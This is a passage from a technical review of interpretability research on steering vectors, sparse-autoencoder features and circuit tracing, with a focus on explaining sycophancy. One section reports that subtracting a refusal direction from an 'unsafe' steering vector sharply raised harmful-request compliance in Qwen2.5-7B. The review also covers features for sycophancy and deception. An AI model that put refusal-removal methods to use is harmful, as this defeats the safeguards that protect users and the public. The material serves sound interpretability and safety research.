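The last step filters the directions. Language models first judge whether each label is relevant to the positive dataset. They then score how well the label matches the direction's effect on 128 new instructions, on a scale from 0 to 2. Directions that average above 1 go to a panel of language models that votes on which ones to keep and removes duplicates. Between two and seven of the 16 directions remained for each combination of model, layer and dataset.

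For the biomedical vector at the later layer of Qwen2.5, the four surviving directions represented cell signalling, medical treatment, research findings and disease. The unsafe vectors split into directions for topics such as hacking, explosives, human trafficking and disinformation. More surprisingly, almost all of them also yielded a direction for refusing requests or calling them illegal. This may be because the unsafe dataset contains more obviously harmful requests, which make a model more likely to refuse.

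#### Removing the refusal component

If the unsafe vector really contains refusal, removing that part should make it better at producing unsafe replies. Hiramatsu and colleagues tested this by subtracting the refusal direction:

new vector = v − (v · r) × r

where v is the unsafe steering vector and r is the refusal direction, both scaled to length 1. They then scaled the result back to length 1 and measured how far the steered models complied with harmful requests on the StrongREJECT benchmark, where 0 means no useful compliance:

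| Model and layer | No steering | Unsafe vector | Unsafe vector without refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, layer 13 | 0.018 | 0.057 | 0.352 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, layer 20 | 0.022 | 0.020 | 0.046 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.084 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 23 | 0.015 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

The "unsafe" vector alone hardly made the models less safe, and it slightly lowered compliance in three of the four cases. After the removal, compliance rose sharply in one case and modestly in two others. The result at layer 13 of Qwen2.5 is strong evidence that the vector contained two opposing components, and a second run of the whole procedure with a different random seed gave a similar score of 0.373. In the later layer of Llama-3.1, removing the component made no clear difference, and the researchers found no refusal direction there in the second run.

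Someone with a sycophancy vector would hope for a result like this. The original vector had a puzzling effect, the decomposition suggested an explanation, and an experiment that could have failed supported it.

#### How much comes from the SAE

Hiramatsu and colleagues also tested whether the separate directions had more consistent effects than the original vector. They steered the models on 128 instructions, asked a language model to name the main concept that steering had added to each reply, and measured how similar the names were. The average similarity was between 0.14 and 0.21 for the biomedical vectors and between 0.33 and 0.46 for the separate directions. The separate directions were also more consistent in three of the four unsafe cases. In the fourth, the original vector was already almost entirely about cyberattacks.

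Some of this improvement comes from the filtering, which selects directions with consistent effects. To measure how much, they replaced the SAE's 16 directions with 16 randomly chosen differences and filtered them the same way. The surviving random differences were more consistent than the original vector in five of the seven cases where any survived. But only 13 survived in total, compared with 36 of the SAE's directions, so the SAE's main contribution was to supply more usable directions.

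They also tried singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard way to find the directions along which a set of vectors is largest. Its directions were about as consistent as the SAE's, but they represented different concepts, including fewer of the harmful topics. Removing the SVD version of the refusal direction at layer 13 of Qwen2.5 raised compliance only to 0.107.

The number of parts depends on how many features the researcher uses. For the unsafe vector at that layer, seven directions remained with 16 features, 18 with 64, and 33 with 128. With more features, hacking split into malware, software vulnerabilities and attacks that overload a website. The researcher has to decide how detailed the description should be, and Hiramatsu and colleagues do not claim that any of these decompositions is the correct one.

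The method also relies heavily on language models as judges. They write the labels, decide which are relevant, score them, remove duplicates and name the concepts in the consistency test. Hiramatsu and colleagues had no human labels to compare with these judgements and do not report how often the judges agreed with one another. If GPT-5.4 tends to describe a subtle change in tone as a change in topic, the later stages may well repeat the mistake. The removal experiment is less vulnerable to such errors. The judges chose which direction to remove, but removing the wrong one would have been unlikely to increase compliance as much as the removal at layer 13 did.

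Applying the method to sycophancy will also require far more than a few hundred contrastive pairs. Because the SAE learns only from the chosen datasets, its 16 directions cannot show how the vector relates to other things the model represents, whereas the features of a general SAE could.

### Does the rebuilt vector still steer?

Whichever method produces the list of features, the researcher can check it by steering with it. This means multiplying each named feature's direction by its coefficient, adding the results, scaling the sum to the length of the original vector and repeating the original experiment. Steering with the remainder, which is the original vector minus the named part, is a useful second test. If the named features change the behaviour and the remainder does not, the list has captured the part of the vector that affects the behaviour. If the remainder changes the behaviour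 just as much, the list has missed some of what produces the effect.

A rebuilt vector can have a high cosine similarity to the original steering vector and still lack its effect. Suppose the steering vector is (10, 1) and the behaviour depends only on the second entry. A rebuilt vector of (10, 0) has a cosine similarity of 0.995 with the original but no effect on the behaviour. In Steering Vector Dissection, the SAE's reconstructions of the steering vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the originals. At a similarity of 0.96, the part of the original at right angles to the reconstruction is 28 per cent of the original's length. The reconstructions used between 9 and 14 of the 16 directions, but at most seven had survived the filtering, so the 0.96 average does not show that the named directions account for the steering vectors.

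It is also not enough for the rebuilt vector to steer more strongly than the original. The anger feature and the optimised task vectors both did so, which makes them better tools but shows that they differ from the vectors they came from. To explain the original, a rebuilt vector should also reproduce its failures and side effects. A rebuilt happiness vector should make the model comply with harmful requests as well as sound cheerful, and a rebuilt sycophancy vector should backfire on the same questions as the original. If the rebuilt happiness vector makes the model cheerful but no more compliant, the cause of the compliance is still in the part of the original vector that nobody has named.

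## Naming features and testing whether they drive the behaviour

Researchers still have to name the SAE features that reconstruct a steering vector. Calling a feature "flattery" suggests both that it is active on flattering text and that the model uses it to flatter. Reading the text that activates the feature can support the first claim, but the second requires an experiment on the model.

### From activating text to a name

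Most researchers name features much as Cunningham and colleagues did, using a procedure that *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) traces to 2023 work on individual neurons by Bills and colleagues. A person could describe a few dozen features but not 65,536, so a language model, called the explainer, reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a short description, such as "praise for the user's question".

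A second language model, the scorer, then tests the description on passages the explainer has not seen. *Group-SAE* (2024) uses two such tests. In detection, the scorer decides which whole passages activate the feature, and in fuzzing, it decides which individual tokens do. Suppose a detection test has ten passages that activate the "praise" feature and ten that do not. If the scorer picks eight of the activating passages and one of the others, it classifies 17 of the 20 correctly, a score of 85 per cent.

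The description depends heavily on which passages the explainer sees. Suppose a feature has a strength of 9 on "what a brilliant question", 4 on "the soup was superb" and 1 on almost any exclamation mark. An explainer that sees only the strongest passages might label the feature flattery, although the full range suggests enthusiasm. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) compared the two approaches on an SAE with 131,000 features for Gemma-2-9B. Descriptions scored significantly better when the explainer saw passages from the whole range of strengths instead of only the strongest.

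*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* follows this advice and shows the explainer up to ten of the strongest passages and five from each quarter of the range. It also makes the test harder by including passages where the feature is off but another feature with a similar direction is on. A scorer can easily tell praise for the user from a random passage about tax law, but needs a more precise description to tell praise for the user from praise for a film. Two language models write the descriptions, and each tests the other's.

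Plausible names can still be wrong. *SAEExplainer* (2026) checked some of the automatic labels on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features, by writing new text to fit them. One feature was labelled "web development instructions", but text about web development did not activate it. It responds to the programming language Dart. Another feature had a label about third-person singular verbs but responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. A detection test against random passages could easily miss the first mistake, because Dart code looks like web development and most random text does not.

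In *SAGE* (2025), a language model proposes several descriptions of a feature, tests them on the SAE and revises them. This also helps with features that respond to more than one thing. But *DECODE* (2026) points out that there is no correct description to compare these with. A low score can mean either that the explainer described the feature poorly or that the SAE learned a feature with no coherent pattern to describe.

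### Clamping and ablation

To find out whether the model uses a feature, researchers change it while the model runs. Clamping fixes the feature at a chosen strength. If the feature has a strength of 1 on some token and a researcher clamps it to 5, the activation changes by four times the feature's direction. Ablation clamps the feature to zero, which removes its contribution and changes nothing where it was already off.

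The SAE's reconstruction error can distort both tests. Suppose an activation is (5, 3), the SAE rebuilds it as (4, 3), and the feature contributes (2, 0) to the reconstruction. Ablating the feature in the reconstruction gives (2, 3). The first entry is now 3 lower than in the original activation, but 2 of that comes from removing the feature and 1 from the reconstruction error. To exclude this error, the researcher can compare (2, 3) with the unedited reconstruction or add the missing (1, 0) back after the edit. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) uses each method in a different experiment.

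Removing almost anything large from an activation may harm the model, so an ablation also needs a comparison. In one of Hoang and colleagues' tasks, the prompt gives arbitrary labels to pairs of words, such as "find" for "produce" and "smell", and Gemma-2-2B has to supply the right label. They took prompts that the model answered correctly and ablated nine SAE features that were active on nearly all of them. Accuracy fell to 18.4 per cent. When they instead ablated 20 random sets of nine features with similar average strengths and frequencies, accuracy averaged 93.6 per cent. The nine features matter to the task as a group, but the experiment does not show that each of them does.

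### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known clamping experiments come from Anthropic. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial product. The SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance.

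The strongest activations of one feature in the largest SAE are almost all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in photographs, although the SAE was trained only on text. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate how well each feature's description fit the text, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean fit), for about 1,000 activations of this feature and of three others. Strong activations scored highly for all four features, but the scores fell as the activations weakened. The bridge feature, for example, is weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks, and a feature for transport infrastructure is weakly active on instructions about which through-holes to use for a mechanical part.

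This might be because the model uses a weak activation to represent low confidence, because the SAE separated the concepts imperfectly, or because the name is slightly wrong. Templeton and colleagues were not too concerned, because the strongest activations affect the model's behaviour most. They had also chosen these four features for being easy to interpret.

They then clamped the bridge feature to ten times its maximum strength, and the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This tested the name on new material, because they had chosen it from text that activated the feature and then used a prompt that did not activate it. The experiment is good evidence of what the direction can make the model do, but weaker evidence of what the feature does on ordinary text, where it normally stays far below the clamped strength.

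The evidence for a feature about errors in code is more varied. The feature is active on misspelled variable names in Python, C and Scheme, and on division by zero, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. Clamping it high on correct code made the model invent an error message. Clamping it to a large negative value on faulty code made the model predict the output that correct code would have given. With a slightly different prompt, the model rewrote the code without the bug, though this result depended on the prompt's details.

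The SAEs also contained features for sycophancy and deception, and changing them affected the model's replies. Templeton and colleagues warn against reading too much into the existence of these features, since knowing about lies is different from lying. Similarly, a feature for flattery might be active whenever the input describes a flattering courtier, without affecting how the model responds to its users.

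They acknowledged that they had measured whether the concept was present when a feature was active, but had no good way to measure how reliably the feature was active when the concept was present. The SAEs were also incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the largest SAE had features for only about 60 per cent of them. They estimated that a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need an SAE with about a billion live features, based on the relation between how common a concept was and whether it had a feature. They also said they had no rigorous way to tell whether the features faithfully captured the model's computations.

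### Features that detect and features that act

Some features mainly respond to what the model has read, while others mainly affect what it writes next. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) give each feature a separate score for each role. They first use the logit lens, which multiplies the feature's direction by the model's final weight matrix to estimate which tokens the direction makes more likely, and keep the top 20. They then take the tokens that activate the feature most strongly. The input score is the share of these tokens that are also in the top 20.

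For the output score, they greatly increase the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and look at the highest-ranked token from the list:

output score = P(steered) − P(unsteered), where P = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

Because the vocabulary is large, the bracket is close to 1 for any token near the top of the ranking, so the score is roughly the increase in that token's probability.

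A feature at layer 8 that responds to the word "primary" has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. When Arad and colleagues steered with it strongly, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature at layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81 for "hair". Steering with it at a suitable coefficient made the model write about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess. A researcher who named the first feature from its activating text would have named it accurately but failed to make the model say "primary" by steering with it.

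Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Features in the first half of each model tended to have high input scores but near-zero output scores, and features in the last third showed the opposite pattern. Both scores were low in the layers between, and few features in any layer scored highly on both.

Discarding features with low output scores made steering more effective. Without filtering, steered texts contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 target tokens. Keeping only features with scores of at least 0.9 raised this to between 1.1 and 1.4, while discarding the same number of features at random made no significant difference. This test is partly circular, since the output score and the success measure use the same list of tokens.

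AxBench provides a more independent test because a language model rates the replies from 0 to 2 for whether they include the concept, follow the instruction and read fluently. In the chat version of Gemma-2-9B, filtering raised the average combined score by 86 per cent at layer 20 (from 0.293 to 0.546) and by 21 per cent at layer 31 (from 0.387 to 0.470). Arad and colleagues describe the improvement as two- to threefold, but they compare their filtered features with the lower unfiltered scores reported in the AxBench paper (0.191 and 0.140).

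Output scores may be less useful for explaining a sycophancy vector. Panickssery and colleagues' vectors worked best about 40 per cent of the way through Llama 2's layers, and at that relative depth most features in the Gemma models had output scores near zero. A feature for deference could change the whole stance of a reply without making any particular token likely after "In my experience,", so a low output score would be a poor reason to leave it out of the explanation.

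### Do features with better names steer better?

If a good description meant that a feature was useful for steering, one could choose features by reading their labels. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea by checking whether more interpretable SAEs were also better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs, 30 for each of three models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity, from about 50 to 820 active features per token. They scored each SAE's interpretability by how well a language model could use descriptions of the SAE's features to predict where they were active. They scored its steering by testing 100 of its features on AxBench.

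Wang and colleagues compared the two rankings with Kendall's coefficient, which measures how often, across all pairs of SAEs, the more interpretable one also steers better. It is 1 if this always happens, 0 if it happens half the time and −1 if it never happens. The coefficient was 0.298, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.42, which means the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65 per cent of pairs. The link was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54. Among SAEs with about 160 or more active features per token, it was too weak to distinguish from chance.

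They also proposed a new way to choose features, which measures how much amplifying a feature changes the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. The average steering scores, out of a maximum of 2, were:

| Model | All features | Chosen by output score | Chosen by change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.328 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.171 | 0.292 | 0.399 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.289 |

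Wang and colleagues report an average improvement of 52.5 per cent over output scores, but the averages in the table rise by only 41, 37 and 13 per cent. They also tried several groups of features for each SAE and kept the group that steered best, which probably accounts for some of the gain. The link between interpretability and steering fell to about zero among the features chosen this way.

This study compares whole SAEs, so it doesn't show whether a clearly described feature steers better than a vaguely described one in the same SAE. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) provides some evidence on individual features in GPT-2 Small, a much simpler model. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Some SAE features responded to one name much more than to the others, which would make them very easy to label. But more selective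 features tended to have less effect on the answer, with a correlation of −0.56.

### When more of a feature means less of its name

Researchers often test a feature's name by steering with the feature at a single strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen argue in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) that this test is too narrow. They varied the strength, steered with several features at once and compared the results with those from random directions.

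One feature in Qwen3-1.7B seemed to represent disclaimers, because it was most active on text such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen asked the model questions about its identity, such as whether it was sentient, and collected 96 replies at each of five coefficients:

| Coefficient | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

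With the feature turned up to +500, the model often replaced the disclaimer with the voice of a contemplative philosopher pondering "the nature of thought". If the feature caused disclaimers, turning it up should have produced more of them, or at least no fewer. The feature's name described the text in which it is usually active, but not the effect of turning it up.

Some of this change may be the model starting to break down. At +500, the replies' vocabulary was less than half as varied as before, and only 12 of the 96 replies avoided repeating whole phrases, compared with 89 without steering. A standard check for broken output, which looks for things like repeated words, found no problems at this strength.

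The replies were much cleaner in Gemma-2-2B. Pushing against a similar feature reduced disclaimers from 97 to 61 per cent of replies and increased the use of a collective "we" voice from 6 to 100 per cent, with almost no loss of vocabulary. The fall in disclaimers is expected from the feature's name, but the new voice is a surprise. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened the 50 highest-ranked features in Qwen3 for similar switches and found no other coherent one, so the single case in Gemma is the best evidence that such switches occur.

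They also suppressed three Qwen3 features together, those for philosophy of mind, disclaimers and wonder. When they suppressed any one of these at the same coefficient, the model still answered a request for a soup recipe normally. Suppressing all three sometimes produced a recipe with meaningless codes in place of quantities and ingredients. This happened in 7 of 72 replies across all the prompts, compared with 6 of 2,400 when they pushed the model about equally far in random directions. It happened in none of the 360 replies when they suppressed five other sets of three active features.

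The random directions and the other sets of features harmed the text in other ways. If Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen had counted every kind of broken reply, the original three features would have looked less damaging than any of the other five sets. A comparison with random features is therefore informative only if it measures the specific effect the researcher attributes to the feature.

### Features with close neighbours

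Steering with one feature also pushes the model along every similar direction, as in the earlier example of agreement and praise. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) found in *Look Before You Steer* that this overlap can partly predict how strongly one has to steer with a feature.

For each feature, the researchers found the smallest steering coefficient that raised the refusal rate on 100 prompts by ten percentage points. They also calculated the feature's average cosine similarity to its 50 nearest neighbours, which requires only the SAE's decoder. Features in crowded neighbourhoods usually needed smaller coefficients. The rank correlation between similarity and coefficient was −0.55 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and −0.29 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, and it was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B. There was no clear relationship near the end of Gemma-2-2B, and there was none in Qwen3-8B among the features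 that achieved the ten-point increase.

Some of the steering effect seems to come from a feature's neighbours. Khan and colleagues compared each feature's neighbours with an average refusal direction, and those of the easily steered features were about 3.4 times as closely aligned with it. This makes crowded features convenient for steering but harder to interpret. A feature that has little to do with refusal could pass a steering test because its neighbours represent refusal. One could check this by subtracting the part of the feature's direction that it shares with those neighbours and steering with what is left.

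The experiments covered only increases in refusal, and the keyword search used to count refusals missed more than 40 per cent of them. Khan and colleagues did not measure side effects. Crowded features might well have more side effects, because pushing along one also moves many others.

### One feature, many effects

A feature that affects the model's output may do so differently in different contexts. Hoang and colleagues developed Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis to measure this. They ablate one feature in up to 64 contexts where it is active and record how the model's scores for all possible next tokens change in each. They then compare the directions of these changes. If every pair has a cosine similarity near 1, the feature pushes the output in nearly the same direction in all of these contexts. If not, they test for simple patterns, such as changes confined to a few directions.

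They applied this to three SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, each with about 65,000 features. Of the features that helped the model recall which country a city is in, 10,632 had effects in at least eight contexts. Only 25 of these had effects in a single consistent direction. About 19 per cent had effects that mostly lay within a few directions, and most of the rest showed no clear pattern.

The other features were active while the model copied words, applied rules from the prompt or translated. Only 3 of 239 had one consistent direction. Hoang and colleagues had selected features that were active across many different answers, which makes this low number less surprising. For example, a feature that helps copy an earlier word has to make "apple" more likely on one prompt and "car" more likely on another.

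A feature for agreeing with the user might behave in the same way. It could raise the score of "yes" after one question and of "5" after the claim that 18 − 12 = 5. Its effects on next-token scores would look scattered, although it would be doing the same thing each time. For a behaviour like sycophancy, it therefore makes more sense to compare how sycophantic the replies are than which tokens changed. A feature could also consistently raise the score of "great" without making the model flatter anyone.

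### A standard of proof

A researcher who wants to claim that an SAE feature drives sycophancy in a chat model should write down the feature's name, the expected effect and the range of steering strengths before testing it. They should then test it on prompts that were not used to choose the feature. Otherwise, with thousands of features and many possible strengths, something will probably appear to work by chance.

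The usual first experiment tests whether the feature is sufficient to cause sycophancy. The researcher raises the feature on prompts where the model is normally candid and checks whether the replies become more sycophantic. The result is more convincing if the feature is raised only to strengths it reaches on ordinary text, and if sycophancy rises steadily with the strength while the replies remain coherent.

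Testing whether a feature is necessary for sycophancy means ablating it on prompts where the model is sycophantic without steering. If sycophancy falls, the feature was contributing to it. If nothing changes, other features may have the same effect. Ablating one of Munigety's name features reduced the model's preference for the right name, but with all 15 ablated the model was still correct on 98 per cent of prompts. These features contributed to the answer but weren't necessary for it, and the same could be true of a sycophancy feature.

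Researchers need two comparisons to show that a feature's effect is specific to sycophancy. Changing other features that activate about as strongly and as often by the same amount should not have the same effect on sycophancy. Changing the feature itself should also have little effect on other behaviour, including agreement with true statements, which Buchan's steering vector reduced along with sycophantic agreement.

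The tests are worth repeating with differently worded prompts. When Munigety reworded the sentences, the name features still responded to the right names, but they affected the answer much less.

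## Tracing which computations carry the effect

Suppose a researcher has shown that a sycophancy vector at layer 13 contains a praise feature, and that this feature makes the model more sycophantic. This doesn't explain what switches the feature on in ordinary text or how later layers use it. Earlier layers might switch it on in response to the user's confident tone or to a request for feedback. Later layers might then raise the score of "great" directly or weaken a feature for pointing out errors. The same features could be active at layer 13 in all of these cases, but a developer who wants the model to correct confident users needs to know which one applies.

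To find out, researchers look for a circuit, the subset of a model's components and connections that carries out a particular behaviour.

### Activation patching

The basic tool is activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in":

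1. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one activation, such as the MLP output at one layer, with the saved one.
3. Measure how far the model's scores move from "Rome" towards "Paris".
4. Repeat this for every activation of interest.

Both prompts are English sentences about where a landmark is, so patching finds the components that handle the difference between the landmarks. Ablation would also pick out components that the model needs for any English sentence. To study sycophancy, a researcher could use the same question with and without the user's opinion as the two prompts.

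The result depends on the direction of copying. Suppose a behaviour requires both components A and B. Copying A alone into a run without the behaviour does nothing, because B is still missing, but overwriting A in a run with the behaviour stops it. If either component is enough, copying A produces the behaviour, but overwriting A doesn't stop it. Some models also have backup components that become active when a researcher disrupts the usual ones. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backups made up for about 70 per cent of the loss, which would make an important component look much less important than it is.

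Patching a component affects everything that depends on it. Path patching restricts the change to one connection at a time. For example, let a be the strength of a deference feature, and suppose it affects the model's preference for agreeing with the user along two paths. One path is direct, and the other goes through a neuron that stays off until a exceeds 1:

preference = a + 3 × ReLU(a − 1)

Suppose a is 0 when the user gives no opinion and 2 when the user gives one. Copying the 2 into the run without an opinion raises the preference from 0 to 5. Patching only the direct path raises it by 2, and patching only the path through the neuron raises it by 3.

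Exact patching requires a new run for every activation, which is too slow for tens of thousands of features per layer. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the slope of the output with respect to each activation:

estimated effect = slope × change in activation

One backward pass, the same calculation that training uses, gives all the slopes, but an estimate from a single slope can be wrong. At a = 0 the neuron is off and the slope is 1, so the estimate is 1 × 2 = 2, which misses the second path. At a = 2 the slope is 4 and the estimate is 8. Integrated gradients, a slower method, averages the slope at several points in between. Here the slope is 1 for half the way and 4 for the other half, so the average is 2.5 and the estimate is 2.5 × 2 = 5, which is correct.

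Attention can cause the same problem. A model divides its attention among the earlier positions in a text, and if one position already receives nearly all of it, small changes to the activations barely change how the attention is divided. *AtP* (2024) notes that the slope is then close to zero even if a larger change would redirect the attention. Its remedy is to recompute the attention exactly and approximate only the rest of the model.

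Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that most of the error in attribution patching comes from how the rest of the network responds to the patch, and little from the patched component. They propose a score that flags unreliable estimates and a correction based on how quickly the slope is changing. Applying the correction in five steps reduced the error by up to 82 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. A single step of the correction would not help in the deference example, because the slope there is constant except for a jump at 1. SAE encoders also switch features on abruptly, and Zhang and Wang did not measure how much error this adds.

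### Circuits made of SAE features

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) applied these estimates to SAE features in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream at every layer of Pythia-70M. Each feature became a node in a graph, as did each SAE's reconstruction error, so that the nodes still added up to the original activations. They then estimated the effect of every node and connection, mostly with integrated gradients, and kept those with the largest effects.

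One of their tests was whether the model chose "is" after "The teacher" and "are" after "The teachers". To measure how much of this behaviour a circuit explains, they set every node outside it to its average value:

faithfulness = (circuit's score − score with all nodes averaged) / (full model's score − score with all nodes averaged)

Across four kinds of sentence, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. The comparison somewhat favors the nodes, because some of them were SAE errors, each of which is a whole vector. Without the error nodes for the residual stream, the circuits explained much less.

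Marks and colleagues examined one circuit by hand, for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb has to agree with "athlete". Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural. Others detect the start of the clause about the managers and help carry the subject's number to the end of that clause, and a third group promotes the matching verb forms. The explanation is sensible, but they had limited the circuit to 86 nodes to keep it readable, and its faithfulness was only 0.21.

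They also used a circuit to remove an unwanted cue from a classifier. The classifier had to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but all the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women, so it could succeed by recognising gender. The circuit behind its decisions contained 67 features. Marks and colleagues read the text that activated each one and the tokens it promoted, judged 55 of them irrelevant to the profession, and ablated those. They tested the result on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses:

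| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on gender | Profession, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After ablating 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After ablation and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The second column shows how well the classifier's answers match the person's gender, so 50 per cent is ideal. After retraining on the original, biased data, the edited classifier did almost as well as one trained on balanced data. Marks and colleagues could not do the same with neurons, because almost none of the neurons in the circuit were interpretable.

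Researchers studying sycophancy often have the same problem. If every sycophantic answer in a dataset both flatters and defers, a probe trained on that dataset may rely on either behaviour. Tracing the probe's circuit and ablating the flattery features would show whether the probe can still detect deference, provided researchers can tell flattery features from deference features.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

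SAE features are hard to use for tracing what happens inside an MLP. An SAE feature typically combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*). The effect of one feature on another through the MLP therefore depends on what else is active.

A transcoder avoids this by replacing the MLP. It is built like an SAE but learns to predict the MLP's output from its input. If the attention and the normalisation are held fixed, the input to each transcoder feature is then a simple sum of contributions from earlier features:

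contribution of s to t = strength of s × connection weight from s to t

For example, if a feature for "Dallas" has a strength of 3 and its connection to a feature for "Texas" has a weight of 0.5, it contributes 1.5 to the "Texas" feature's input. If another feature contributes −1, the total is 0.5, and the "Texas" feature becomes active if its threshold is below 0.5.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. This shortens the chains researchers have to follow. In an 18-layer model, the average path from the prompt to the output had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for single-layer transcoders.

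When the largest cross-layer transcoder replaced all the MLPs in that model, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50 per cent of test prompts. To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add back the part of each MLP output that the transcoder misses, as an error node, and keep the attention from the original run. These corrections guarantee that the output matches the original model's exactly.

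Researchers draw the contributions as an attribution graph whose nodes are features, input tokens, errors and possible outputs. The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of connections. Removing the less influential nodes typically makes the graph ten times smaller and reduces the share of the behaviour it explains by about 20 per cent.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 30 million features. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The graph also shows a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

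They tested this explanation by changing the features in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the ones for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Replacing the Texas features with California features made it answer "Sacramento". These tests are strong evidence for the intermediate step, because a model that had only memorised the link between Dallas and Austin would not be expected to name California's capital.

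Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from those successes, and say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

### How refusal steering spreads through a model

Steered models are convenient for patching because the two runs being compared can use the same prompt. Cheng and colleagues ran three open chat models, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B, with and without a refusal vector, and compared the activations on the same text. They used integrated gradients to estimate how much each connection after the steering layer contributed to the change in the model's next token, and averaged the results over whole replies.

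They then steered each model again but allowed the vector's effect to travel only along the most important connections, setting all the others to their unsteered values. Roughly 10 per cent of the connections were enough to recover 85 per cent of the effect on the model's token scores:

| Model | Connections needed | All connections | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 900 | 8,790 | 10% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13,500 | 124,441 | 11% |
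| Qwen 3 8B | 16,100 | 195,865 | 8% |

The remaining connections recovered almost none of it on their own.

Cheng and colleagues compared the circuits for their difference-in-means and trained vectors in Gemma and Llama. The vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, but about 90 per cent or more of the connections in the smaller of two circuits were also in the larger. A circuit found with one vector also worked well for the others, while random circuits twice the size recovered less than 10 per cent of the effect. The circuit alone may therefore not be enough to tell two vectors apart. If vectors for flattery and deference shared a circuit in the same way, researchers would still have to find out how the signals they send through it differ.

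Each head in the models' attention layers computes scores, which determine the positions it reads from, and values, which are the information it copies from those positions. Freezing all the scores at their unsteered levels reduced the success of steering by only 8.83 per cent on average. Freezing the values reduced it by 64 per cent. The vector therefore acts mainly by changing what the heads copy, and has little effect on which positions they read from. This may be partly because steering adds the same vector at every position, which does little to favour one position over another.

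Cheng and colleagues also calculated what the vector contributes directly through each head, by multiplying it by the head's value and output weights. They then used the logit lens to see which tokens each result promotes. One of the trained vectors in Gemma itself promoted meaningless strings such as "httphttps", but its product with one head's weights promoted "prohibition" and "forbidding". These examples were selected from each head's top 20 tokens, so they probably make the heads look more coherent than they are. In another head, the vector's contribution worked against the steering.

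Cheng and colleagues reached this explanation without an SAE. It covers where the effect travels, which part of attention matters and some of what the heads add. Besides using features, researchers can find a mechanism by patching whole components or multiplying a vector by the model's weights. Neurons may be another option. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits through MLP neurons and found that the neurons were as sparse a basis as SAE features.

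But the study left the MLPs largely unexplained, even though removing the vector's direct effect on them reduced steering success by 45 per cent. It also covered only refusal, with one steering layer per model. Sycophancy may depend more on attention, since a model has to find the user's opinion before agreeing with it.

### A feature graph of a steered model

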